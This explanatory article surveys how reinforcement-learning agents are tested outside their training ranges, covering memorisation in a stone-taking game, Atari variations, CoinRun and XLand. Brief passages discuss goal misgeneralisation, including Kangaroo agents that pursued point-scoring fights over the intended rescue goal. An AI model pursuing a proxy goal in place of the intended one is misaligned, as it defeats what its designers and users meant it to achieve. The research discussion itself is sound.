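# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents generalise beyond the numerical ranges they were trained on

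## Training ranges, held-out ranges and what a score measures

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a robot simulation or a board game, and receives a numerical reward that is higher when things go well. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. For example, a policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart takes in the positions and speeds of the pole and cart and returns a push to the left or right.

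Most of the algorithms share one cycle, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out in its chapter on the subject. The agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and then observes the next state and the reward. Over many such steps the algorithm adjusts the policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the aim as choosing the policy π that maximises the expected sum of rewards from a starting state s₀:

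$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. The average covers only situations that the environment produces, so what the policy would do in any other situation doesn't affect it.

Most training environments contain numbers that somebody had to choose, such as the length of a pole, the number of stones in a heap or the number of digits in an addition problem. An agent trained on a narrow range of these numbers can score very well within that range. That score doesn't measure how the agent will perform outside the range, and researchers disagree about how closely the two are related.

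### A family of tasks

The usual mathematical description of a single task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. One such process describes one pole of one length. To describe poles of every length at once, researchers use an extension due to Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. They had visitors to a website in mind, whose behaviour depends on age, location and device, none of which changes during a visit. Their contextual Markov decision process is a set C of contexts together with a function that assigns a full decision process to each context c:

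$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, p^c, r^c, \pi_0^c)$$

Every member of the family has the same states S and actions A. The transition probabilities p, the rewards r and the starting distribution π₀ may depend on the context c. The context can change only between episodes, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

Where the context is a number, or a short list of numbers, it is an environment parameter. The training range is the set of parameter values that the agent could meet during training. A test then needs two distributions over the parameter, one for training and one for testing, an arrangement that Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made standard notation. Write J(π, p) for the average return of policy π when the parameter comes from distribution p:

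$$J(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[V_\pi(c)\right]$$

where V_π(c) is the policy's expected return on the task with parameter c. The in-distribution score is J(π, p_train). The generalisation gap is the difference between that score and the score on the held-out tasks:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, p_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, p_{\text{test}})$$

The test measures zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training on the held-out tasks before the second measurement. This condition matters because a policy with no general method can learn a handful of new cases from a little extra practice. A test that allowed this practice would no longer distinguish such a policy from one that had the method from the start.

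Held-out tasks can differ from the training tasks in several ways. Suppose an agent trains on poles of 0.5 and 1 metre. A test at 0.75 metres is interpolation, because the new value lies between trained ones, while a test at 2 metres is extrapolation, because it lies beyond the largest trained value. Both tests change only the pole's length. A new problem type, such as balancing two poles hinged end to end, is a larger step because it needs a different method or a new combination of known methods.

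Much of the literature studies a milder case than any of these. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) defines the generalisation gap for training and test tasks drawn from the same distribution. A small gap shows that the agent did more than memorise its training samples, but it does not measure performance on parameter values that the distribution never produces. Most of the dispute is about these out-of-distribution values.

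### What an in-range score leaves open

Developers often track training with an advancement score, which counts how far the agent gets, such as steps survived with the pole upright, levels cleared, or the largest puzzle solved. If all the tasks come from the training range, the score measures progress only on that range. This follows from the formula for J. Two policies that act alike in every situation the training tasks can produce have the same score on p_train, even if they differ everywhere else. Running longer evaluations or averaging more episodes makes the estimate of that score more precise but cannot distinguish the two policies.

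A perfect in-range score can be some evidence of how an agent will perform at other values, but only if we also assume something about which kind of policy training tends to produce.

Some experiments cannot show whether an agent generalises beyond its training range. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) describes a network that learns from a teacher's correct moves to play Nim, a game in which players remove stones from several heaps. The board always has 20 heaps of at most 15 stones. The network has four binary inputs for each heap, 80 in all, and one output for each of 320 possible moves, so it cannot represent a twenty-first heap. The paper states that its results do not establish correct play on unseen board sizes, which no score on 20 heaps could establish.

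### The heap game

A simpler game shows exactly how two such policies differ. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Ferguson solves it by working backwards from the end. A player who faces one, two or three stones takes them all. A player who faces four must leave one, two or three, and so loses to a competent opponent. With five, six or seven, the player can leave four and win. With eight, every move leaves five, six or seven, so the player loses.

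The pattern repeats forever, so the losing heaps are the multiples of 4, and the right move from any other heap is to leave a multiple of 4. If the opponent then takes x stones, the player takes 4 − x, so the heap shrinks by exactly 4 each round until the player brings it to zero.

Suppose an agent trains on starting heaps of up to 20 stones and always moves first. It can force a win from fifteen of the twenty heaps, all except the multiples of 4. Training might produce either of two policies. One has learned to leave a multiple of 4. The other has memorised the right move for every heap up to 20, and above 20 it takes one, two or three stones with equal probability. Against a perfect opponent, both win from all fifteen winnable heaps, so they get the same in-distribution score and the same score on any advancement measure that counts heap sizes beaten.

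From 23 stones, the right move is to take three and leave 20. The memoriser does this one time in three. When it does, it wins, because it knows every heap it faces from then on. Otherwise, the opponent leaves 20 and keeps the advantage to the end. From 27, the memoriser has to guess right twice, first to leave 24 and then to leave 20, and from 31 it has to guess right three times.

| Starting heap | Lucky guesses the memoriser needs | Memoriser wins | Multiple-of-4 policy wins |
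|---|---|---|---|
| Any winnable heap up to 20 | 0 | always | always |
| 23 | 1 | 1/3 | always |
| 27 | 2 | 1/9 | always |
| 31 | 3 | 1/27 | always |

For any winnable heap of n stones above 20, the memoriser's chance of winning is (1/3)^(⌊n/4⌋ − 4), where ⌊n/4⌋ is n divided by 4 and rounded down.

The size of the drop depends on what the test counts and on the opponent. Above 20, the memoriser finds the right move a third of the time at every winnable heap, so a test that scored single moves would give the same 33 per cent at 23, 27 and 31. If the test counts whole games won, the score collapses, because one wrong move loses the game. An opponent that moved at random would often fail to exploit a wrong move, which would make the memoriser look far better than it is.

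The example also shows a weakness in the generalisation gap. With 23, 27 and 31 as equally likely test heaps, the gap is 0 for the multiple-of-4 policy and 1 − 13/81, or about 0.84, for the memoriser. A third policy, which has learned nothing and picks any legal move at random, wins about 16 per cent of the winnable games in range if the perfect opponent takes one stone whenever it has no winning move. Most of those wins come from games that start with three stones or fewer. The random policy wins almost no games outside the range, so its gap is about 0.15. By that measure it generalises much better than the memoriser, although it doesn't play better from any heap. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test score.

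Real agents do memorise in a similar way. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained agents on full Nim, with several heaps, using AlphaZero's method of learning through self-play. Nim also has a short exact rule: a winning move leaves heap sizes that total zero when written in binary and added column by column without carrying. The agents got worse as the boards grew, and played competently only with fewer than ten heaps. On large boards, the network's suggested moves were no better than guesses. Zhou and Riis argue that neural networks struggle to learn from examples whether a column holds an odd or even number of ones, and that the agents had largely memorised positions that came up often. The agents failed on large boards even when they trained on them, so the result is more about whether training finds the rule at all than whether a learned rule carries over to new sizes.

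They also show how narrow a training range can be when the rules of the game look broad. Suppose a board has one heap of two stones and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both stones from the larger heap. Every move after that removes a single stone, so neither player can make a mistake. An agent that always starts from this board can win every game after learning only that first move. If the heap of two is instead accompanied by 37 single stones, the agent needs to know whether 37 is odd. Zhou and Riis call an agent that wins from the standard start a champion, and one that finds the best move in every legal position an expert. Win rates from the standard start only measure whether an agent is a champion.

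The discussion so far applies to agents that learn the game from scratch. Large language models are trained on text that includes Nim before any reinforcement learning begins. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that the strongest models played Nim optimally or nearly so even when the researchers disguised the rules. Under one disguise, GPT-5.4 played close to perfectly although it identified the game as Nim in only about 76 per cent of its reasoning summaries. A heap of 31 may therefore not be new to such a model in any useful sense.

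### When the problem type changes

If players can now take up to four stones, the reply that keeps control after an opponent takes x stones is 5 − x, so the right rule is to leave a multiple of 5. What happens to the policy that learned to leave multiples of 4?

From a heap of 21, 22 or 23 stones, the policy follows the old rule and takes one, two or three, leaving 20. This is correct because 20 is a multiple of 5 as well as of 4. If the opponent then takes one, two or three stones, the heap is 19, 18 or 17, and the old rule leaves 16. The opponent can take one stone to leave 15 and force a win. If the opponent takes four stones from the 20 instead, the heap is already 16, and none of the old rule's three moves leaves a multiple of 4. A test of the first move alone would pass this policy on all three starting heaps. It would fail the policy on 26, 27 or 29, where the old rule leaves 24 or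 28 and the right move leaves 25. Of any twenty consecutive heap sizes, sixteen are winnable under the new limit, and the old rule gives the right first move on three of them.

Whether a change in the allowed moves creates a new problem type or only changes a number depends on the method one has in mind. If the move limit is k, the rule "leave a multiple of k + 1" covers both games, and an agent that trained on several limits might well find it. An agent that trained only with a limit of three had no way to tell whether the 4 in its rule was a constant or one more than the limit, so it needs a new method for the new game. Other changes don't fit the formula. If players may take one or four stones but not two or three, the losing heaps are those that leave remainder 0 or 2 on division by 5, as *NIM Games*, a handout based on notes by William Gasarch, proves by induction. If they may take one,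 three or four, Ferguson finds remainders of 0 or 2 on division by 7. Working backwards from the end solves all of these games, so a policy that actually carried out that procedure would have met no new problem type in any of them.

Irpan and Song argue that a benchmark for generalisation should admit at least one policy that is optimal on every training and test task. With 26 stones, the right move is to take two under the old limit and one under the new. A policy that sees only the number of stones cannot be right in both games, so the observation has to include the limit. Similarly, if the tester changes gravity for a simulated robot and the policy sees only the positions and speeds of the joints at one instant, it cannot tell which gravity it is in, so a low score reflects missing information.

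### Shortcuts and learned rules

A shortcut is a regularity that earns reward in the training range and fails outside it. The memoriser's table is the simplest example. Other shortcuts are harder to spot because they look like skill. Irpan and Song describe image features that track the agent's progress through a training task but are irrelevant to the task itself. In a video game, for example, the scenery might scroll as the character advances, and a policy could time its jumps by the scenery instead of the obstacles. It would clear the training levels but fail on a level with different scenery.

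A learned rule is an internal procedure that gives the right actions for reasons that also hold outside the training range. For example, "leave a multiple of 4" works at 23 stones for the same reason as at 7: the opponent can take at most three stones, so the player can always reply with a move that brings the total taken to four. This reasoning holds for a heap of any size, but it depends on the move limit, and the rule fails when that limit changes. The same procedure is therefore a learned rule with respect to heap size and a shortcut with respect to the move limit. A claim that an agent "learned the rule" is incomplete unless it specifies which parameters can change without breaking the rule.

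A tester cannot tell from scores alone which of the two an agent has. The memoriser wins a third of its games from 23, so a tester who played one game from there would have a one in three chance of being fooled. From 31, the chance is one in 27. A policy can also remain competent outside the training range while pursuing the wrong aim, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

Researchers hold four main views of what scores inside and outside the training range mean. One is that high scores inside the range mostly reflect fit to that range. Another is that training on sufficiently varied tasks produces real transfer to new ones. A third, which concerns language models, is that reinforcement learning mostly selects skills the model already had. The fourth is that a drop outside the range need not mean the agent failed to learn the rule. They disagree about what counts as outside training, whether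 the score inside the range predicts the score outside it, and whether success outside it proves that the agent learned a rule.

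## The view that in-range scores mostly reflect fit to the range

Many researchers think that a high in-distribution score mainly reflects how well an agent suits the conditions it trained in. Their evidence is that scores often collapse when experimenters change one aspect of a task the agent has apparently mastered, sometimes even when the change makes the task easier. Critics raise a similar worry about language models whose answers go wrong when someone changes the numbers in a mathematics problem.

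For a long time, researchers usually trained an agent on a video game or a simulated robot and reported the reward it collected in that same environment. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this encourages memorisation. A simulator is a fixed program, and often only the random seed, a number that determines the starting state, varies between episodes. An agent that trains long enough on one seed can memorise that case.

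They therefore trained agents on some seeds and tested them on 100 others. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, agents with few training seeds did worse on the unseen ones, but about ten seeds were enough to close most of the gap. On Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box, five were enough. When the researchers put out five boxes and told the agent which one counted, agents trained on 100 seeds still did worse on unseen ones.

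In a second experiment they corrupted the reward by dividing the possible states into three regions and, with some probability, multiplying the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for a given seed. Agents trained on a single seed learned this meaningless pattern, while agents trained on 100 seeds had too many patterns to memorise and followed what remained of the true reward. The same algorithm could therefore memorise or generalise, depending on how much its training varied. However, all these seeds came from one distribution, so the experiments do not show what happens at parameter values that training never produced.

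### A protocol for parameter ranges

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the first common protocol for testing whether agents generalise beyond their training ranges. They used six control tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), MountainCar (driving a car up a hill), Pendulum (holding a single pendulum upright), Acrobot, and two tasks in which the agent makes a simulated robot walk, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

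Each task has three versions. The Deterministic version (D) fixes every parameter at its default. The Random version (R) draws new values at the start of each episode, uniformly from an interval around the default. The Extreme version (E) draws them from two further intervals, one just below the Random interval and one just above it. These are the values for Hopper:

| Hopper parameter | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
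|---|---|---|---|
| Power (multiplies the force of the joints) | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1000 | 750 to 1250 | 500 to 750 or 1250 to 1500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the Extreme version, all three parameters leave their Random intervals at once. The robot might have weak joints, a heavy torso and low friction together, but never just one of these problems, so the test can't show which parameter caused a failure. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E, which makes its lower scores there unsurprising. The more informative results are how much the drop varies between tasks and how well agents do after training on R.

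The researchers counted successes instead of adding up reward. A CartPole episode succeeds if the pole stays up for at least 195 of 200 steps, and a Hopper or HalfCheetah episode succeeds if the robot walks 20 metres. Reward is hard to compare across settings because a robot with a heavier torso uses more energy, which lowers its reward even if it walks just as well. Reward formulas also differ between implementations of the same task, and designers often adjust them to help an agent learn.

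Training on each version and testing on each gives nine pairs. DR, for example, means training on D and testing on R. In the main experiments an agent trained for 15,000 episodes and then faced 1,000 test episodes. Packer and colleagues reduced the nine success rates to three figures:

$$\text{Default} = DD, \qquad \text{Interpolation} = RR, \qquad \text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{DR \times DE \times RE}$$

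The Interpolation figure is the in-distribution score of an agent trained on a range. The Extrapolation figure is harder to interpret because it mixes two kinds of agent. DR and DE come from agents trained on one fixed setting, while RE comes from agents trained on a range. If the success rates for DR, DE and RE are 40, 20 and 80 per cent, Extrapolation is their geometric mean, 40. It is also 40 if the rates are 80, 40 and 20 per cent, although the agent trained on a range then succeeds in the Extreme version only a quarter as often.

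The main comparison used two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much each update changes the policy. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains the policy alongside a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The table shows the average for PPO and four contrasting cases, all using a small network with no memory of earlier steps.

| Algorithm and task | Default (%) | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
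|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, average of six tasks | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| PPO, Hopper | 85.54 | 39.68 | 10.36 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 96.62 | 95.02 | 38.51 |
| PPO, MountainCar | 99.96 | 84.12 | 90.21 |
| A2C, CartPole | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.63 |

The average understates how far PPO fell on the tasks it had learned. PPO never succeeded on Pendulum, even at the default setting, so that task adds zero to both the Default and Extrapolation averages. Without Pendulum, the three averages are about 94, 78 and 58, and the fall from Default to Extrapolation is 36 points instead of 30.

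The comparison between HalfCheetah with PPO and CartPole with A2C best supports the view. Both agents appear to have nearly mastered their tasks in the first two columns, but outside the range HalfCheetah scores 39 and CartPole scores 94. The mixed formula matters less for CartPole, because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, so a figure of 93.63 requires each of its three parts to average at least 82. HalfCheetah's low figure could come largely from the agents that trained on a single setting.

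In MountainCar, values far from the default are not necessarily harder. Packer and colleagues suspected that the Extreme version contained many light cars with strong engines, and a map of the rewards supported this. A high score on that version may only mean that the hill was easy to climb.

They also tried two methods designed for changing conditions. EPOpt trains on every episode for the first two-thirds of training, then only on the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² gives the network a memory of its recent actions and rewards so it can adapt to its current setting. With PPO, EPOpt raised average Interpolation to 85.15 and Extrapolation to 59.26, but with A2C it mostly failed to train. RL² was hard to train and gave no clear advantage. Even the best combination scored 26 points lower on Extrapolation than on Interpolation.

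### Unfamiliar states at familiar settings

An agent can also fail with every parameter at its training value if it starts from a state it doesn't normally reach. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid and earns reward for filling in each line segment, and the game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent could do well by learning one good route.

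The researchers built their own version of the game, in which they could change the board directly. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. When they filled in one line segment before play began, the agent earned roughly a tenth of its usual reward, although the change had brought it slightly closer to finishing the level.

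They then tried five kinds of change: removing some enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, filling in one to four segments, and starting the player somewhere else. None of the resulting boards could occur in training. The agent did worst with filled segments and with new starting positions. It often stood still until an enemy caught it, sometimes without filling any segments. It also consistently overestimated how much reward it would earn from unfamiliar states, whereas its estimates in the original game had small errors and were about as often too high as too low.

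To check whether the altered games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of change. The agent trained with filled segments earned 77 per cent of the original agent's score in the original game, and the one trained with random starting positions earned 90 per cent, so those boards were quite playable. The agent trained without enemies earned only 14 per cent, so a low score in that condition is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

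Longer training raised the agent's reward in the original game but slightly lowered its performance on the altered boards. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the reward on those boards.

The researchers had to create states in Amidar that no player could reach, whereas Lan, Zhang and Hsieh used states that other successful agents had reached in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023). They trained 160 agents to move four simulated robots, with ten agents for each combination of robot and algorithm. One agent, the stranger, controls the robot for a while, and then the test agent takes over. The test agent passes if the robot stays up for another 500 steps.

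The handover has to happen in a state from which success is possible. The researchers recorded 200 runs by each stranger, kept the 100 with the highest reward, and took five states from each of those runs. The strangers rarely fell when they continued from these states themselves. The table gives failure rates for PPO and for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Each stranger trained with the same algorithm as the test agent, but from a different random seed.

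| Robot | PPO, own run (%) | PPO, after a stranger (%) | SAC, own run (%) | SAC, after a stranger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The robot, the physics and the task are the same in both columns for each algorithm. Lan and colleagues saw that each agent balanced by holding the robot's upper body in a particular posture. Postures differed between agents, so an agent that took over had to bring the robot into its own posture without letting it fall. A map of the states visited by six Humanoid agents showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. The ordinary score measured how well an agent balanced in its own posture. The Ant's scores hardly fell because a four-legged robot is difficult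 to tip over, so the difficulty of the relay test depends on the robot's body.

### Atari games made easier

When a changed task is harder than the original, a lower score might reflect the extra difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by making games easier or changing only how they looked. They altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Their HackAtari collection has more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. The agents trained only on the original games.

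Pong, a simple form of table tennis, shows why an easier game can expose a shortcut. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that agents relied on the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. This was hard to see from the usual diagnostic images, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choices. The ball and both paddles lit up, as they would for an agent following the ball.

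The altered version freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent. This does not disadvantage a player who watches the ball. The PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15, where 21 is a perfect win and −21 a total defeat.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited people online to play 15 games, each with one variation, and analysed results from 128 participants. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then was tested for 15 minutes on the original and 15 on the altered version. The table compares their results with those of PPO, IMPALA (an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once), and a PPO agent that saw masks marking the positions of objects instead of the full picture.

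| Change to the game | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with object masks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball approaches | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → 12 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 290 → 4 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
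| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 | −3 → −1 |

Freeway comes closest to testing a number outside the training range. The agent guides a chicken across a road, and in the test the cars are stopped, so their speed of zero is lower than any in training. This makes crossing trivial, but PPO still lost about three quarters of its score.

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers first subtracted the score R of an agent that acts at random from the score M, and then measured the relative change:

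$$\text{Change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

A value of −100 per cent means that the agent does no better than random play. A random agent scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO's change there is about −85 per cent. IMPALA lost the least performance among the agents that were given the full image, but it still lost more than half on 10 of the 15 games. People did better on the altered version in 13 games and worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

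The human results are not decisive. People always played the altered version last, after about half an hour with the original, so some of their improvement may be practice. Most of them were also poor players to begin with. In Pong their scores improved by 55 per cent, but they still lost heavily, and in the altered game they scored only about three points more than PPO. A sample instruction page for Freeway also states that the cars are stopped, although the researchers asked participants to work out what had changed. The comparison still supports the claim that the altered versions were not harder to play, which is enough to rule out extra difficulty as the reason for most of the agents' losses.

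Giving agents objects instead of pixels helped with some changes but not others. The object masks left out the boxer's new colour, so the agent using them still scored 96. That agent also coped fairly well with the frozen paddle, but it never crossed the road in Freeway and scored nothing in Kangaroo. SCoBots, agents that choose actions using decision trees over object properties, lost less than 30 per cent on nine of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents lost heavily on most changes to gameplay. A shortcut can be a relation between objects, such as between the height of one paddle and the height of the ball, and a cleaner description of the objects doesn't remove it.

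Kangaroo also shows why the reason for a drop in score matters. The game awards points for punching monkeys as well as for collecting fruit and reaching the kangaroo's child. Blüml and colleagues observed that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. When the monkeys are removed, an agent that relied on fighting loses its main source of points, and a score of zero shows that it had no other. This may be goal misgeneralisation, which is a different fault from misjudging where a ball will go.

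### Did the agents have any reason to learn more?

One objection is that it is unfair to call the result a failure to learn, because the agents did what they were trained to do. In ordinary Pong, watching the opponent's paddle works as well as watching the ball, so the training games don't favour either policy. Similarly, nothing in Amidar rewards an agent for coping with a board it will never see.

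People who think in-range scores mostly reflect fit to the range can accept nearly all of this, because their claim is only about what we can infer from a score.

The objection does count against the stronger claim, made by Blüml and colleagues, that the drops demonstrate an inability to learn meaningful policies. Their agents trained only on the original games, so the experiment can't show whether they were unable to learn such policies or didn't need to. The relay experiments come closer to separating the two. Lan and colleagues trained new SAC agents that sometimes began an episode from a state saved earlier in their own training, usually one from which the agent now expected little reward. On Humanoid, the failure rate after a handover from another SAC agent fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent. The new agents trained for the same number of steps as the ordinary ones and earned slightly more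 reward in the ordinary test. The algorithm could therefore learn a more general way of balancing, but ordinary training had included too few situations that required it.

Still, a lack of need to adapt can't explain every failure. The PPO agents that trained on the Random version of Hopper had to cope with changing power, density and friction to earn their reward, yet they succeeded in only 39.68 per cent of new episodes from that version. PPO with EPOpt succeeded in 80.78 per cent, using the same kind of network and the same observations. Such a network could therefore learn a much better policy, but PPO on its own usually didn't find it.

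## The view that varied training produces real transfer

Many researchers accept that agents often fail outside their training range, but they say this happens because the range is too narrow. They argue that if training covers enough different cases, the easiest policy to learn will be one that also works on new cases.

The argument is about how much an agent must store. Suppose an agent plays the heap game from heaps of up to 20 stones under five different move limits, and can see which limit applies. A table of right moves needs 100 entries, one for each heap size under each limit. Doubling both the number of heap sizes and the number of limits raises this to 400 entries, while the rule "leave a multiple of one more than the limit" stays the same length.

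Every training case adjusts the same weights in a neural network. Training strengthens a behaviour that helps with one case only when that case comes up, and other cases may undo it in between, whereas every case strengthens a behaviour that helps with all of them. As the number of cases rises, each one comes up less often, so the shared behaviours become stronger relative to the specific ones. The corrupted-reward experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this account, since their agents memorised the meaningless pattern of a single seed but not the patterns of 100 seeds.

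However, varied training only encourages an agent to learn what the training cases have in common. If no training heap exceeds 20 stones, a policy that works only up to 20 is not penalised.

### More levels of the same game

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built for the purpose. A program generates each level from a random seed. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle on the way is fatal.

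The researchers used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on a new level every episode. They then tested each agent, without further training, on levels it had never seen. They ran the experiment with a small three-layer network and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
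|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had almost perfect training scores but failed on a third of new levels. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, or roughly two million episodes, so an agent with 100 levels met each one about 20,000 times, while an agent with 16,000 met each one about 125 times. As the training set grew, the small network's score on its training levels fell by ten points while its score on new levels rose by 21. This is expected from the argument that a network stops memorising when the training set is too large for its capacity. The deeper network's training score barely fell, and it still closed the gap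 between its scores on training levels and new ones.

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68 per cent of new ones, and it took about 128,000 mazes to reach 99 per cent. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the average score on the training levels themselves rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains more easy levels, where an agent can learn skills it needs for the hard ones.

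These results concern new levels within the range used in training. The same program generated the training and test levels, and no test maze exceeded the maximum size allowed in training. The curve is therefore strong evidence that varied training prevents memorisation, but it provides little evidence about extrapolation. It also can't show what the agents were aiming for, because an agent that seeks the coin and one that just runs right would score the same.

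### New games in a generated world

DeepMind varied the rules of the game as well as the levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional simulated world in which a program generates the terrain, the objects and each player's goal. Goals combine simple relations such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. For example, an agent might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by keeping a black cube on the orange floor. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals. The agent sees its own goal and a first-person view, but not its reward.

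The researchers set aside 1,678 combinations of world and game, which they paired with seven kinds of co-player to make 11,746 test tasks. The program that generated training tasks rejected any that overlapped with this set. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide and seek. The program would have produced many of these 42 very rarely or never.

The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could have solved. This is a weak criterion, because one rewarded step out of 900 satisfies it. A better measure compares the agent's score on each game with the best score that a mixture of DeepMind's trained agents could achieve. The agent's median score was 112 per cent of that reference, and its tenth-percentile score was 82 per cent, so it did well on most of the test set.

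The hand-written tasks show more clearly how far the transfer went. In one, the target stood on a high ledge with no ramp, which could not happen in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. The researchers caution that throwing things may be what the agent does when nothing else works. In another experiment, they changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did about as well as if it had started the episode with the new goal.

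The agent failed completely at other tasks. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and stayed there, and its training worlds had never contained a place it couldn't escape. It also failed when it needed to build several ramps or lead another player to a particular spot. Even the new games it succeeded at often recombined familiar parts. It had never played hide and seek, for example, but it had played games in which its goal was to see the other player and the other player had a different goal.

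DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team followed up with *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which added hidden rules that the agent has to discover. For example, two objects might vanish when they touch and a third appear in their place. The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier ones, although its network weights don't change. Its first attempt tests ordinary zero-shot transfer, while later attempts test whether it has learned a way of learning that carries over to new tasks.

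On over 80 per cent of 1,000 unseen tasks from the training distribution, AdA scored higher when given more attempts. The number of attempts did go beyond its training range. Training episodes had between 1 and 6 attempts, and AdA kept improving when the researchers allowed it 8 or 13. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, although some players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores.

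The team also directly tested the effect of task variety by training agents of the same size on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. The larger pool led to higher scores on unseen tasks, especially harder ones, and the larger of the two networks tested benefited more from it. But AdA failed on a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

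Variety alone was not enough in either project. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so both teams selected tasks to match the agent's current ability. When Stooke and colleagues removed this selection in the later stages of training, the tenth-percentile score fell by about 65 per cent. AdA performed much worse on both first and later attempts when its training tasks were chosen uniformly at random.

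### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

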